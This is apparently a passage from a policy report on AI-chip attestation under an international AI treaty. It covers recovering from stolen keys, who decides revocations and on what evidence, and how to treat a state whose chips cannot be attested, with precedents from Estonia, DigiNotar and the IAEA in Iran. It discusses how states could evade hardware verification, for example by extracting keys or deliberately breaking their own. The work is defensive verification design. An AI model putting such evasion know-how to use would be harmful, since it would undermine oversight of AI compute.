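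After a reset, someone still has to confirm that the new identifier belongs to the real processor. The draft lets verifiers decide which signers they trust. A holder state's own endorsement would not be enough, but the draft allows the signer and the owner to be different, so treaty inspectors could sign. A reset also doesn't repair flawed hardware, so the holder can attack the new key in the same way as the old one.

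Intel has shipped part of the system. According to the forum post, the tools had not yet appeared, but the July draft links to open-source programs that create and check endorsements. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Benny_Intel writes that the generator's first release only extracts identifiers and that the generator will later be included in Intel's standard attestation packages. The format is still a draft and covers Intel's processors, not GPUs.

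Google already offers a simpler check for its own data centres. Flashbots, which develops blockchain infrastructure, reports that anyone can look up a processor's identifier in a public Google register to learn whether the machine belongs to Google. Flashbots would prefer Intel's endorsements because any hosting company could issue them, but it adopted Google's check because it was available. A treaty register would work in much the same way, but inspectors would run it instead of Google.

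### Estonia's identity cards

Estonia restored a national fleet of identity cards in 2017, largely without this kind of visit. Each card contains a chip with private keys, which people use to log in to public services and sign documents. At the end of August, researchers warned the authorities that the chips in about 760,000 cards generated weak keys. An attacker with enough computing power could work out a card's private key from its public key. The government announced the problem in early September and suspended the affected certificates on the night of 3 November.

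Cardholders could renew their certificates online or at a service point until the end of March 2018. Remote renewal was possible because the flaw affected only keys for RSA signatures. The same chips could generate sound keys for elliptic-curve signatures, so most cards needed new software and certificates but no new hardware.

The government suspended the certificates without evidence that anyone had forged a signature. It could wait two months because breaking each key took a lot of computation, and it used the time to prepare the renewal. A treaty body that learned of a predictable generator might also be able to wait if the attack took a lot of computation, but it could not if the attack were the five-day search described earlier.

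Estonia could also rely on its cardholders to cooperate, because they did not want others to sign in their names. A holder state might prefer a renewal process it could cheat by submitting public keys whose matching private keys it already has. A treaty could reuse the technical part of Estonia's recovery, but it would still need proof that each new key was generated inside a chip.

### Spare keys and second chains

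Estonia was lucky that its chips had a second way to make keys. A treaty could require a fallback from the start. Each chip could receive several identity keys during manufacture, and the treaty body could register all their public halves while only one key was in use. After a theft, verifiers would switch the fleet to the second key without visiting the chips.

Whether spare keys work depends on how the thief got the first key. Power analysis measures a chip while it computes with a key, so it reveals nothing about a key the chip has never used. A spare would survive that attack at least until the chip started using it, giving time to fix the firmware. If the thief opened the package and read the fuses, the thief probably got the spares too. Spares would also fail if they came from the same predictable generator as the first key, or if one wrapping key protected them all. They should therefore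 come from different generators and be protected separately.

A more ambitious design gives each chip two independent certificate chains, with different keys, circuits and issuing authorities. In a related arrangement, according to the Ritual employee's post, attestations from Microsoft's cloud service combine Intel's certificates with Microsoft's own, which makes them stronger evidence of a machine's location but much harder to verify. Flashbots has designed a protocol that also combines a root of trust from the chip maker with one from the data-centre operator.

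Suppose each chain has a 10% chance of failing during the life of the treaty, and the failures are independent. A forger who needs both signatures succeeds only if both chains fail, which has a probability of 1%. But if the verifier always insists on both, the chance that at least one failure stops the fleet is

1 − 0.9² = 19%,

nearly twice the risk with a single chain. The better rule is to require both signatures in normal times and accept one, with extra inspections, while somebody repairs the other. The fleet then becomes unattestable only if both chains are broken at the same time.

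Independence is hard to achieve. If both keys are in one package, the same microscope attack could expose both. A separate security module from another maker would be a better second chain, but the holder might unplug the module, move the GPU elsewhere, and leave the module signing for it. The module and the GPU would need a physical or cryptographic link that inspectors could check.

### Replacing the chips

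If the hardware is flawed and has no sound second chain, on-chip attestation can be restored only by guarding or replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues accept that states may have to replace insecure AI chips. Replacing a million chips at $30,000 each would cost $30 billion. Making them would take about three months at the rate NVIDIA reportedly shipped data-centre GPUs in 2023, but production could start only once a corrected design existed. Scher and Thiergart estimate that more secure chips would take at least two years, which suggests that the design would take most of the time.

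Replacement also leaves a million working GPUs behind. They can train models as well as before, so a holder state that kept them would have twice as many chips, half of them unable to attest. The treaty would have to require inspectors to witness the old GPUs' destruction or keep them in sealed storage. This would be expensive for the state, which might suspect that the flaw was a pretext to make it scrap its computing capacity.

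It may be cheaper to keep the chips and verify them from outside. Baker and colleagues think engineers could retrofit insecure chips with network taps and power sensors that have their own security hardware. Both approaches still have unsolved technical problems, and the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware beside the chip. If operators replace a fifth of their chips each year anyway, verification would depend mainly on this equipment for about five years, while new chips with sound keys gradually replace the old ones. Installation also takes time, so if the treaty's parties ordered the equipment only after a fleet-wide flaw appeared, they would have neither attestation nor a substitute in the first months.

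## Who decides on a revocation, and on what evidence?

Restoring a fleet can take months or years, so a wrong decision to revoke can cause long disruption. At present, the chip maker alone decides whether to revoke. Intel, for instance, updated its own revocation lists after the TEE.fail demonstration. AMD has the same power over its server processors. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), AMD keeps the root key in dedicated security hardware and uses it only to sign one key for each processor family. The family key then signs each chip's certificate.

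Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, subject to American courts and regulators. A foreign state that thought one of them had wrongly revoked its chips' keys could complain to the company or try suing in an American court, but it would have no say in the decision.

### What the draft treaties provide

No published draft of an AI treaty appears to specify who may revoke an attestation key. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Its tables include on-chip verification, chip registries, operating licences and kill switches, but not key revocation. It leaves out proposals about institutions, so a rule on revocation could exist in a document it did not cover. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) treats the choice of an institution to oversee verification, including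 whether it should be international, as a political question.

A few texts address similar decisions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require chips to be powered off if a technical body found that current methods could not give enough assurance about them. Baker and colleagues suggest that revoking a distrusted maker's key might transfer the maker's authority over chip software to a verifier. They also want several parties to approve any enforcement action, but do not say who would sign a revocation.

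*Article III* of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the most detailed voting rules. The draft is meant as an illustration, and its writers say they are not well-versed in international law. It would set up an agency with a technical secretariat and a 15-member Executive Council. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the secretariat could immediately change certain limits, such as the cap on training computation. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This procedure does not cover keys, but it could work for them.

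### Five possible decision-makers

A treaty could leave revocation to the chipmakers or give it to someone else. The ratings below are judgements, since no treaty has applied any of these arrangements to AI chips.

| Who decides | Speed | Expertise | Bias | Risk of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker | Days | Best knowledge of the design | Sales, and pressure from its home state | Low |
| The holder state | Hours, if it wants to | Knows the site | Severe if it is the thief | High in the cases that matter most |
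| A technical secretariat | Days | Good, if makers share their designs | Depends on staff and funding | Low |
| A vote of the parties | Weeks | Borrowed from advisers | Allies vote together | Moderate, or high with vetoes |
| A shared signing key | Days | Borrowed from advisers | Depends on who holds the shares | Depends on the number required |

The chipmaker has to be involved no matter who decides, because it understands the chip best and often hears about flaws first. But it has an incentive to play down a flaw that would require it to replace a million chips.

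A holder state should always be able to request revocation of its own chips' keys, for instance after a burglary. Others must be able to request it too, because a state that stole its own keys would never do so. The holder state's requests also need checking, since it could falsely report a theft to take its chips out of attestation.

A technical secretariat looks like the best choice for routine cases. It can act quickly and hear from both sides, and no single party can stop it. Large cases are harder, because few governments would let international civil servants cut off half their data centres without political approval.

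Under *Article III*, ten of the council's 15 members make a quorum and most decisions need a simple majority, so six votes could be enough. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. The draft allows 24 hours to seek consensus before a vote, which is fast for a body of governments.

### Three signatures out of five

After a vote, someone still has to sign the revocation list. Whoever holds the signing key could refuse to sign, or could revoke a certificate without a vote. If the list needs signatures from several parties, each party votes by signing it.

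The simplest method is to give five parties a key each and have verifiers accept a revocation list only if at least three of the five have signed it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes pseudocode that does this for updates to an AI chip's security processor. The program ignores signatures from anyone not on its list of approved signers, counts each signer once, and accepts the update if it has enough valid signatures.

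Alternatively, the five parties can hold shares of a single key. For example, if the secret is 7, the shares can be computed from the formula f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x², keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The five parties receive f(1) to f(5), which are 1, 1, 7, 8 and 4. The first three can recover the secret by computing 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 3 − 3 + 7 = 7, and any other three can do so with different multipliers. Two parties learn nothing about the secret, because every possible secret has a formula of this kind that fits their two shares. Real systems use numbers with nearly 80 digits, and in threshold signature schemes three parties can sign together without assembling the key.

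Under either method, revoking a certificate takes three of the five parties, so two parties can't revoke one alone or block the other three from doing so. If a rule requires k signatures out of n, blocking takes n − k + 1 parties. (*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives n − k, which is one too few.) Any two groups of three share at least one member, so if two conflicting lists appear with the same number, at least one party must have signed both. If the parties sign with separate keys, the others can see who it was.

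The required number also determines how well the system copes with absent or careless parties. Suppose that each party responds in time with a probability of 90%, that a thief has a 5% chance of stealing any given party's key, and that all these events are independent:

| Signatures required | Parties needed to block | Chance that enough respond | Chance that a thief gets enough keys |
|---|---|---|---|
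| 1 of 5 | 5 | 99.999% | 23% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 92% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 59% | 0.00003% |

A three-of-five rule does well in both columns, but the table doesn't account for politics. If the United States and China each have one reliable ally among the five, the fifth party decides every disputed case and will come under great pressure. If the other three parties are all neutral, they could revoke an American or Chinese certificate over the objections of both powers. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to negotiate a veto for themselves for this sort of reason, though they study the approval of new rules for chips rather than revocation.

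A veto would be disastrous if the state that held it had stolen the key. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar danger, in which a state finds a way around the restrictions on its own chips and then refuses to sign any update that would repair them. A treaty could exclude the holder state from its own case and require three signatures from the other four parties. Two of those four could then block a revocation, and the chance that enough of them respond falls to 95%. The UN Charter similarly requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Security Council votes on its peaceful settlement, although Council members have seldom applied this rule in recent decades.

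Excluding a party is easy with separate keys, because the verifier can see who signed. With a typical threshold scheme, the signature looks the same whichever three parties took part, so the verifier cannot enforce the exclusion. Five separate keys are therefore the better choice for a treaty, even though they make the revocation lists slightly longer.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also proposes different requirements for different changes, such as a supermajority to update the whole system and fewer signatures to make a small adjustment. For keys, that could mean two signatures to suspend a chip's certificate, three to revoke it, and four to revoke those of a whole fleet. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) discusses a regulator's key for licensing chips, and notes that such choices are not purely technical and depend on which organisations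 regulate the chips.

### What proves a theft

The strongest evidence is a valid signature on a fresh challenge during the isolation test, which is enough on its own to prove theft. Other states don't have to trust the accuser, because they can verify the signature and check the inspection record themselves. A leaked private key is equally conclusive.

A published attack is evidence that a chip design is vulnerable. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, researchers used software alone to extract the secret seed from which one generation of AMD processors derives its attestation keys. With the seed, they could forge attestation reports for any firmware version. The demonstration gave AMD's customers reason to worry about every processor of that generation, but it did not show that anyone had attacked a particular one.

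Statistical anomalies, such as a mismatch between chips' attestation verdicts and metered electricity use, can have innocent explanations. Intelligence reports are harder to weigh, because the agency will usually not reveal how it knows and may work for a government that wants the revocation. Either is a good reason to send an inspector. If the holder state refuses to admit the inspector, that is also evidence. Baker and colleagues note that, as in nuclear non-proliferation, a treaty could presume that a state which refuses to cooperate has broken the rules.

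The authority can revoke a leaked key without deciding who was responsible, because the key is useless for attestation whether the holder state, a rival or a corrupt factory worker took it. Separating revocation from blame makes revocation faster and easier for the holder state to accept. Accusing a state of cheating requires much more evidence than showing that a key was taken, and a different procedure.

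### How sure must the authority be?

The authority can make two mistakes. If it revokes a sound key, the verifier loses sight of chips that were reporting honestly, at a cost B. If it leaves a stolen key in place, the verifier goes on accepting forgeries, at a cost F. Let p be the probability that the key is compromised. The expected cost of revoking is (1 − p)B, and the expected cost of doing nothing is pF. Revoking is better if

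pF > (1 − p)B,

which rearranges to

p > B/(B + F).

If accepting forgeries and being unable to verify honest chips are equally harmful, the authority should revoke a key when theft is more likely than not. If accepting forgeries is nine times as harmful, it should revoke when the probability of theft is above 10%. Requiring 95% certainty, the standard of a criminal court, makes sense only if being unable to verify honest chips is 19 times as bad as accepting forgeries, and few treaty parties would agree that it is.

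Suppose the power meter at a site with 5,000 chips reads much higher than the chips' verdicts would explain. Wrongly revoking the keys would cost $20 million for inspectors and sensors until the chips had new certificates. The parties put the harm from a hidden training run at $180 million. The threshold for revoking is therefore a 20/(20 + 180) = 10% probability that the keys are compromised.

Before the anomaly, the authority thought there was a 0.1% chance that someone had copied the site's keys. It now has to ask how much more often each piece of evidence would appear if they had. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic (Bayes' rule) is standard:

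| Evidence | How often it appears if the keys are stolen | How often it appears if they are not | Probability of theft afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter mismatch | 80% | 2% | 3.8% |
| Report from a neutral state's agency | 50% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Report from a rival state's agency | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |
| Mismatch and rival's report | | | 7.4% |
| Mismatch and neutral report | | | 17% |
| Mismatch and a signature during isolation | | | 98% |

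The last row assumes that the isolation test detects one copied key in ten and that inspectors leave one chip in 10,000 connected by mistake. Even without the meter reading, a positive test would raise the probability from 0.1% to 50%, well above the threshold. A second positive test by another team would remove nearly all the remaining doubt.

The mismatch does not justify revocation, either on its own or combined with the rival's report. It does when combined with the neutral report, but only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. If the agency became suspicious because it had seen the same meter reading, the authority would be counting one fact twice.

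Suspension needs less evidence than revocation because it is reversible and costs less. If two weeks of suspension cost $500,000 and two more weeks of forgeries would cost $20 million, suspension is justified once the probability of compromise exceeds about 2.4%. The authority should therefore suspend the site's certificates as soon as it sees the mismatch, then send inspectors.

In a real dispute, the parties would argue about B and F as much as about p. A holder state that valued B at $100 million and F at $50 million would demand a probability above 67% before revocation. Its rival might value B at $10 million and F at $490 million, and want revocation at 2%. It would be better to agree on the thresholds when drafting the treaty, before anyone knows whose chips will come under suspicion.

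### DigiNotar

In 2011, the Dutch company DigiNotar had both the evidence that it had been compromised and the power to keep quiet about it. DigiNotar issued certificates for websites, including many run by the Dutch government. An intruder broke into its systems and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one dated 10 July that let its holder impersonate Google.

DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July. It revoked the false certificates it found but did not tell the public or the browser makers. It had missed the false Google certificate, which somebody used to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. An Iranian user reported a browser warning at the end of August. On 29 August, 41 days after DigiNotar found the intrusion, the browser makers began to withdraw their trust from the whole company.

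The Dutch government wanted an exception for certificates that DigiNotar had issued under the government's own root. Mozilla at first continued to accept them, but stopped within days, after the government reconsidered. Microsoft released an update that rejected all of DigiNotar's certificates, but at the government's request delayed it in the Netherlands for about a week so that officials could replace certificates on public websites. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

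The delay was defensible, because an immediate cut-off would have disrupted public services and most of the people exposed to the extra risk were Dutch. Under an AI treaty, the risk would fall on other states. If a holder state got an extra week for its chips, its rivals would face another week of possible forgeries. The holder state should therefore give something in return for any extension, such as allowing inspectors at the site until it ends.

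The browser makers also did not need DigiNotar's agreement to stop trusting it. Governments could likewise distrust a rival's chip even if a treaty body declared its certificate valid. If the body clears chips on weak grounds, governments will keep private lists of the ones they distrust.

### Twenty-four hours or five days

Certificate authorities and browser makers have developed fairly strict rules through an industry body, the CA/Browser Forum. An authority must revoke a website's certificate within 24 hours if the customer asks, or if it obtains evidence that somebody has compromised the private key. The same deadline applies if a proven method can easily compute the private key from the public one. If a demonstrated attack merely exposes the key to compromise, the authority should revoke the certificate within 24 hours and must do so within five days.

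These rules suit AI chips quite well, because they require the fastest action when the evidence concerns a particular key and allow more time when it concerns a weakness. The deadlines also start when the authority receives the evidence, so it cannot gain time by postponing a meeting.

Certificate authorities sometimes miss revocation deadlines. In July 2024, DigiCert discovered a mistake in how it had checked that customers controlled their domains, and it had 24 hours to revoke about 83,000 certificates. Some customers said they could not replace theirs in time without interrupting critical services, and one obtained a temporary restraining order from a federal court in Utah. DigiCert gave customers in exceptional circumstances a few more days. A treaty authority based in one state could face a similar order, so its founding agreement would have to protect its decisions from national courts.

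Entrust, another large authority, delayed revoking about 26,000 certificates with a formal defect that year because customers wanted more time. In June 2024, Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing a pattern of compliance failures over several years. Browser makers can impose that penalty because customers can switch to other authorities. A treaty would probably have only one authority, so its members would need another way to discipline it, such as dismissing its director.

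The industry's experience suggests that a short revocation deadline works only if replacements are ready. A 24-hour deadline is realistic for one chip, but it is realistic for a fleet only if spare keys or outside sensors are already in place.

### Passports and tachographs

Governments already exchange certificates with states they do not trust. The chip in an electronic passport holds data that the issuing country has signed, and border officers in other countries check the signature. Each country runs its own top certificate authority and revokes its own certificates. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets the rules and runs a directory through which countries can share certificates and revocation lists. Countries must publish a revocation list at least every 90 days, and within 48 hours of a revocation.

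Each country, not the agency, decides whether its own passport-signing key is compromised. This works because a country wants foreign borders to accept its passports and usually has no reason to protect a forger. A border officer who doubts the chip can also inspect the booklet and question the traveller. An AI treaty could copy the directory and the deadlines, but it could not leave revocation to a state that might have forged its own verdicts.

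Digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel, have a more centralised system. A European Commission laboratory in Ispra, Italy, runs the root authority, which certifies national authorities and can revoke their certificates if their keys are compromised. The national authorities certify the equipment and drivers' cards in their countries. Some countries outside the EU take part under a UN agreement on road transport.

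This is the nearest working example of a technical secretariat with power over states' certificates. The countries involved accept a root controlled by one bloc because only drivers' working hours are at stake, not a military advantage. For AI chips, the two largest powers would be very unlikely to accept a root that either of them controlled, but they might accept the same structure if the root required several signatures.

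### Suspend first, decide later

A treaty could combine the speed of experts with the authority of governments, following the 30-day rule in *Article III*:

1. Within 48 hours of a credible report, the technical secretariat suspends the certificates if the probability of theft exceeds the lower threshold. It gives all parties its reasons.
2. Within two weeks, inspectors isolate and examine a sample of the chips.
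3. By day 30, the council decides whether to revoke the certificates or lift the suspension. If it revokes, at least three of the five signing parties sign the new list.
4. The holder state can appeal to a panel that took no part in the decision.

This seems better than any of the five arrangements alone for disputed cases, because the experts cannot impose anything permanent and the politicians cannot delay the first response. It is slower than necessary for clear cases. If someone has published a private key, a council has nothing to discuss, and the secretariat should be able to revoke that one certificate within 24 hours.

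The secretariat's power to suspend chips also needs limits. It might suspend up to 1% of a state's chips on its own and need the council's approval within two days for more. Otherwise it could halt monitoring of a whole country's chips over a 3% chance that their keys were compromised. It also shouldn't be able to suspend the same chips again on the same evidence when the 30 days run out.

Under *Article III*, an emergency measure lapses if the council fails to decide. With a quorum of ten out of 15, six members could end a suspect site's suspension by staying away. If suspensions continued by default, the accusers could prolong one by stalling. Aarne and Petrie address a similar problem with expiring approvals for chip software, and suggest that a majority could extend approval of the old version when the parties cannot agree on a new one. For keys, the default could depend on the inspection.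 The suspension would lapse if inspectors had full access and found nothing, and continue if the holder state had kept them out.

An isolation test that detects no copied key is not enough to count as "found nothing." In the example above, a clean result from a test that catches one copied key in ten would lower the probability of theft only from 3.8% to 3.5%, still above the threshold for suspension. If inspectors also examined the chip packages with a method that exposes nine thefts in ten, and found no signs of tampering, the probability would fall to about 0.4% and the authority could lift the suspension. An honest state could therefore clear its chips, provided the suspected attack leaves marks.

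A state appealing a revocation cannot answer an intelligence report it has not seen. The treaty could let such reports trigger a suspension and an inspection, but require that a final revocation rest on evidence the holder state can examine. This would stop a government from getting a rival's chips revoked on its word alone. Some real thefts would go unproven, but that is tolerable if the verifier can keep watching the site by other means.

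The appeal panel would need chip engineers as well as lawyers, and a deadline of perhaps 60 days. The certificates should stay revoked during the appeal, or every holder state would appeal to gain time. Because a final revocation is permanent, a state that won its appeal would need new certificates. If the panel found that the keys had been sound, the authority could certify the same keys again, and the verifier could count the verdicts it had stored in the meantime.

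## How should a state be treated when none of its chips can be attested?

If a state has bought only one chip model and researchers find a flaw in that model's hardware, the authority may have to revoke the attestation keys of all the state's chips at once. Recovery can take years, and in the meantime the chips compute as fast as before. The other parties have to decide what to conclude from the missing attestations, and what the state may do with its chips until someone can verify them again.

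### Compliant, in breach or not verifiable

A treaty body would need three possible findings. It would find a state compliant if the evidence rules out a forbidden training run large enough to matter, in breach if the evidence shows that the state broke a rule, and not verifiable if the evidence does neither. A finding of "not verifiable" would leave undecided whether the state had complied. Revoking the keys of all the state's chips would, on its own, support only this third finding.

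If the treaty treated "not verifiable" as a breach, a state whose 300,000 chips had a flaw in their permanent start-up code would face penalties for a mistake by engineers at a foreign company. A rival could trigger those penalties by publishing an attack on the chips.

If the treaty instead treated "not verifiable" as compliance, a state could escape monitoring by breaking its own keys. It would only have to develop an attack on a few chips, publish the method anonymously and wait for the authority to revoke the remaining chips' keys. Investigators might never learn who was responsible, because a working attack looks the same whether a student or an intelligence service posts it. So the rules have to give tolerable results even when nobody knows why attestation failed.

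### When does it pay to break one's own keys?

A small game with invented payoffs shows the incentives. A state gains 100 from full lawful use of its chips, and a forbidden training run would add 60. If the verifier catches the run, the state loses 200. With working attestation, the verifier catches it 80% of the time, so the expected payoff from cheating is 100 + 60 − 0.8 × 200 = 0. The state therefore obeys, which gets it 100.

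If the state becomes unattestable, its payoff depends on the rule:

| Rule for an unattestable state | State obeys the cap | State trains secretly |
|---|---|---|
| Presume compliance (10% chance of catching a run) | 100 | 140 |
| Presume breach (loss of 200 at once, nothing more to lose) | −100 | −40 |
| Apply fallback checks and limits (60% chance) | 85 | 25 |

Deliberately breaking the keys lowers a state's payoff by another 5. Under a presumption of compliance, a state that breaks its keys and then trains in secret still gets a payoff of 135, so it has good reason to do both. A presumption of breach removes that incentive, but it is ruinous for a state whose chips are faulty. That state also does better by cheating, because it has already been punished. Under the fallback rule, a state that breaks its keys gets a payoff of at most 80, and one that loses attestation by accident still does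 best by obeying the treaty.

The same reasoning works without the numbers. Let L be the value of lawful use, G the gain from a forbidden run, P the penalty and d the chance of detection, with subscripts a for attested and u for unattestable. The best a state can do in each condition is

Vₐ = max(Lₐ, Lₐ + G − dₐP)

Vᵤ = max(Lᵤ, Lᵤ + G − dᵤP).

If K is the cost of breaking the keys, doing so doesn't pay as long as Vᵤ − K ≤ Vₐ. K may be very small, so the safe condition is

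Vᵤ ≤ Vₐ.

A state must never have more freedom when its chips can't be attested than when they can, counting both what it is allowed to do and what it could do without being caught.

If attestation deters cheating, Vₐ equals Lₐ, and the condition requires that Lᵤ ≤ Lₐ and

dᵤ ≥ (G − (Lₐ − Lᵤ))/P.

In the example, that is (60 − 15)/200, so a 22.5% chance of detection is enough to deter a state from breaking its keys. An unlucky state loses the 15 whether it cheats or not, so that loss doesn't deter it from cheating. To keep it honest, the verifier needs dᵤ ≥ G/P, which is 30%.

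Most penalties might matter little to a very powerful state. If P were only 50, dᵤ would have to exceed 100%, so no amount of monitoring would deter a secret run. Only limits that reduce G would help, such as switching off so many chips that the run would take years. The fallback rules should therefore restrict what makes a large run possible and otherwise burden the state as little as possible, because every unnecessary burden gives a rival a reason to publish an attack.

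### Iran and the loss of continuity of knowledge

Nuclear inspectors have long had to deal with losing track of a state's activities. They use the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record of where material and equipment are and what has happened to them. The IAEA's experience in Iran shows how that continuity can be lost and what it takes to restore it.

In February 2021 Iran stopped the additional monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. It let the IAEA's equipment keep running but held the recordings under seal in Iran. IAEA (2022) explained that this arrangement was meant to let inspectors recover continuity of knowledge if Iran returned to the deal. The arrangement resembles a verifier storing verdicts from a suspended chip. In June 2021 an incident at a centrifuge component workshop in Karaj damaged some of the equipment and destroyed data. An IAEA text on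 the Iran Watch website concludes that full continuity could no longer be recovered.

In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring cameras. About 40 others stayed because Iran's basic safeguards agreement required them, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. The Arms Control Association reported that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the gap in monitoring would be a "fatal blow" to the nuclear deal within three to four weeks. Crisis Group quotes him as saying that nobody can enter an agreement "without knowing what your baseline is". That September he said that to establish a new baseline, inspectors would have to determine whether the sealed recordings were complete and accurate, then address the period with no recordings. The Jewish Press (2022) reports his warning that considerable challenges would remain "even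 then".

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found in one resolution that Iran's failures to cooperate over undeclared material constituted non-compliance and, separately, that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists what the agency could no longer establish a year later, including the size of Iran's uranium stockpile, its number of centrifuges and whether it had stopped enrichment. The agency still had an estimate for 13 June 2025 of 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, which would need little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

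The position had not improved by November 2026. Grossi wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. This is a finding of "not verifiable", and the agency did not accuse Iran of diverting anything. The agency also makes such findings site by site. It inspected the Bushehr power plant during 2026 and left it off the list of places it could not verify.

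To restore a baseline, the agency wants Iran to report on the affected sites and material and then give it access to check the report. Iran owes such a report after events such as attacks or earthquakes (Castanet, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*), so the duty doesn't depend on who caused the loss. Iran replied in February 2026 that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Its ambassador told a meeting in November that holding Iran responsible meant blaming the victim, according to the state broadcaster (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the same meeting (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

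An AI treaty should copy the separate findings and the duty to report regardless of fault, but its drafters should not expect "not verifiable" to remain a neutral label. The IAEA's Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, the first such referral in 20 years, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The Business Times notes that military action followed the agency's findings twice in 18 months. The agency's standing also suffered. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) recounts how Iran accused Grossi of partiality after the June 2025 finding.

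Chips also pose a problem that uranium does not. If inspectors find all the uranium, they can weigh it again. They can recount a million GPUs too, but the count won't tell them what the GPUs computed during the gap, and a model trained in that time is a file that somebody can hide on a few storage drives. The verifier can only calculate an upper limit. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, a fleet working on nothing else could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in:

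| Unattestable chips | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours |

### What can replace attestation, and how soon?

Inspectors who arrive a week after a large fleet loses attestation are already too late to rule out a run of that size. The useful fallbacks are therefore those that can start within days, or that were recording before the failure. The start times below combine published estimates with judgement, and all assume that the holder state cooperates:

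| Fallback | What it can show | What it can miss | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | The declared chips are present | What the chips compute | Days |
| Switched-off, sealed clusters | These chips compute nothing | Undeclared chips elsewhere | Days |
| Electricity meters | Rough level of activity | The kind of work | At once, where meters exist |
| Limits on data links | Groups of chips are unlikely to train together | Small runs, very sparing communication | Weeks to months |
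| Staff interviews and informants | Hidden projects that many people know about | Small, loyal teams | Weeks |
| Network taps and re-run samples | Whether the work matches its declaration | Work that bypasses the tap | Years, unless built beforehand |

Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure no chip leaves the building. A state could still run a forbidden job on chips that the cameras are monitoring.

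Electricity meters can detect that computers are running but are poor at identifying what they are running. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready for coarse detection only, because a climate simulation can draw as much power as a training run. He found no published study of how often such monitoring raises false alarms. Classifiers that combine power with other measurements have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but the operators of those data centres were not trying to deceive anyone.

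Power meters are much better at confirming that a cluster is off than at detecting hidden use at a running site. If a running site draws 10 MW and the meter is accurate to 2%, the error of 200 kW could hide nearly 300 GPUs at 700 watts each. At a site that is supposed to be switched off, a 200 kW draw would be obvious. A seal on the power supply and a camera would make it even harder to use the chips unnoticed.

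Switching off all the chips would also stop hospitals, companies and ministries from using existing AI models. Scher and Thiergart favour a restriction that would let this work continue. Operators would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could still carry users' questions and the models' answers, because text is small, but they would hamper training across many groups, which requires the groups to keep exchanging large updates to the model.

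For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full exchange is 200 GB. This takes about 44 hours over a link of 10 megabits per second, so a training run with 100,000 exchanges would last about 500 years. The same link can carry some 300,000 words or word fragments every second, though. One group working alone would need six years to perform 10²⁵ operations.

The limit weakens as engineers find ways to train with less communication. If the groups exchanged updates only once every 500 steps, the 500 years would shrink to one, and compressing each exchange tenfold would cut that to about five weeks. The limit would therefore need regular revision, and inspectors would have to check that nobody had laid another cable. Scher and Thiergart believe the limit needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the state's code, which makes it the most attractive early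 limit on use.

Large-scale training could resume only with stronger evidence. A verifier could re-run samples of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, or use a tap to read the traffic between chips. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing can't be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one suitable monitoring device in under two years, then retrofit it to existing chips. A state whose chips can't be attested before such methods are ready would wait a long time to resume large-scale training.

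Using informants requires no new hardware, but a party to the dispute should not pay them. The US State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. According to The Business Times, Iran objected that the reward could turn IAEA inspectors into American spies, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had to promise to try to protect confidential information. A treaty body could avoid some of this suspicion by running its own reward programme and keeping inspectors out of it.

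### From a question to a shutdown

Bake​r and colleagues propose escalating responses for a verifier with ambiguous evidence. The verifier first asks for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. If the answers don't settle the matter, it investigates particular sites or people more intensively, for example by inspecting more chips at random. The expense of these investigations gives states a reason to keep their records in order.

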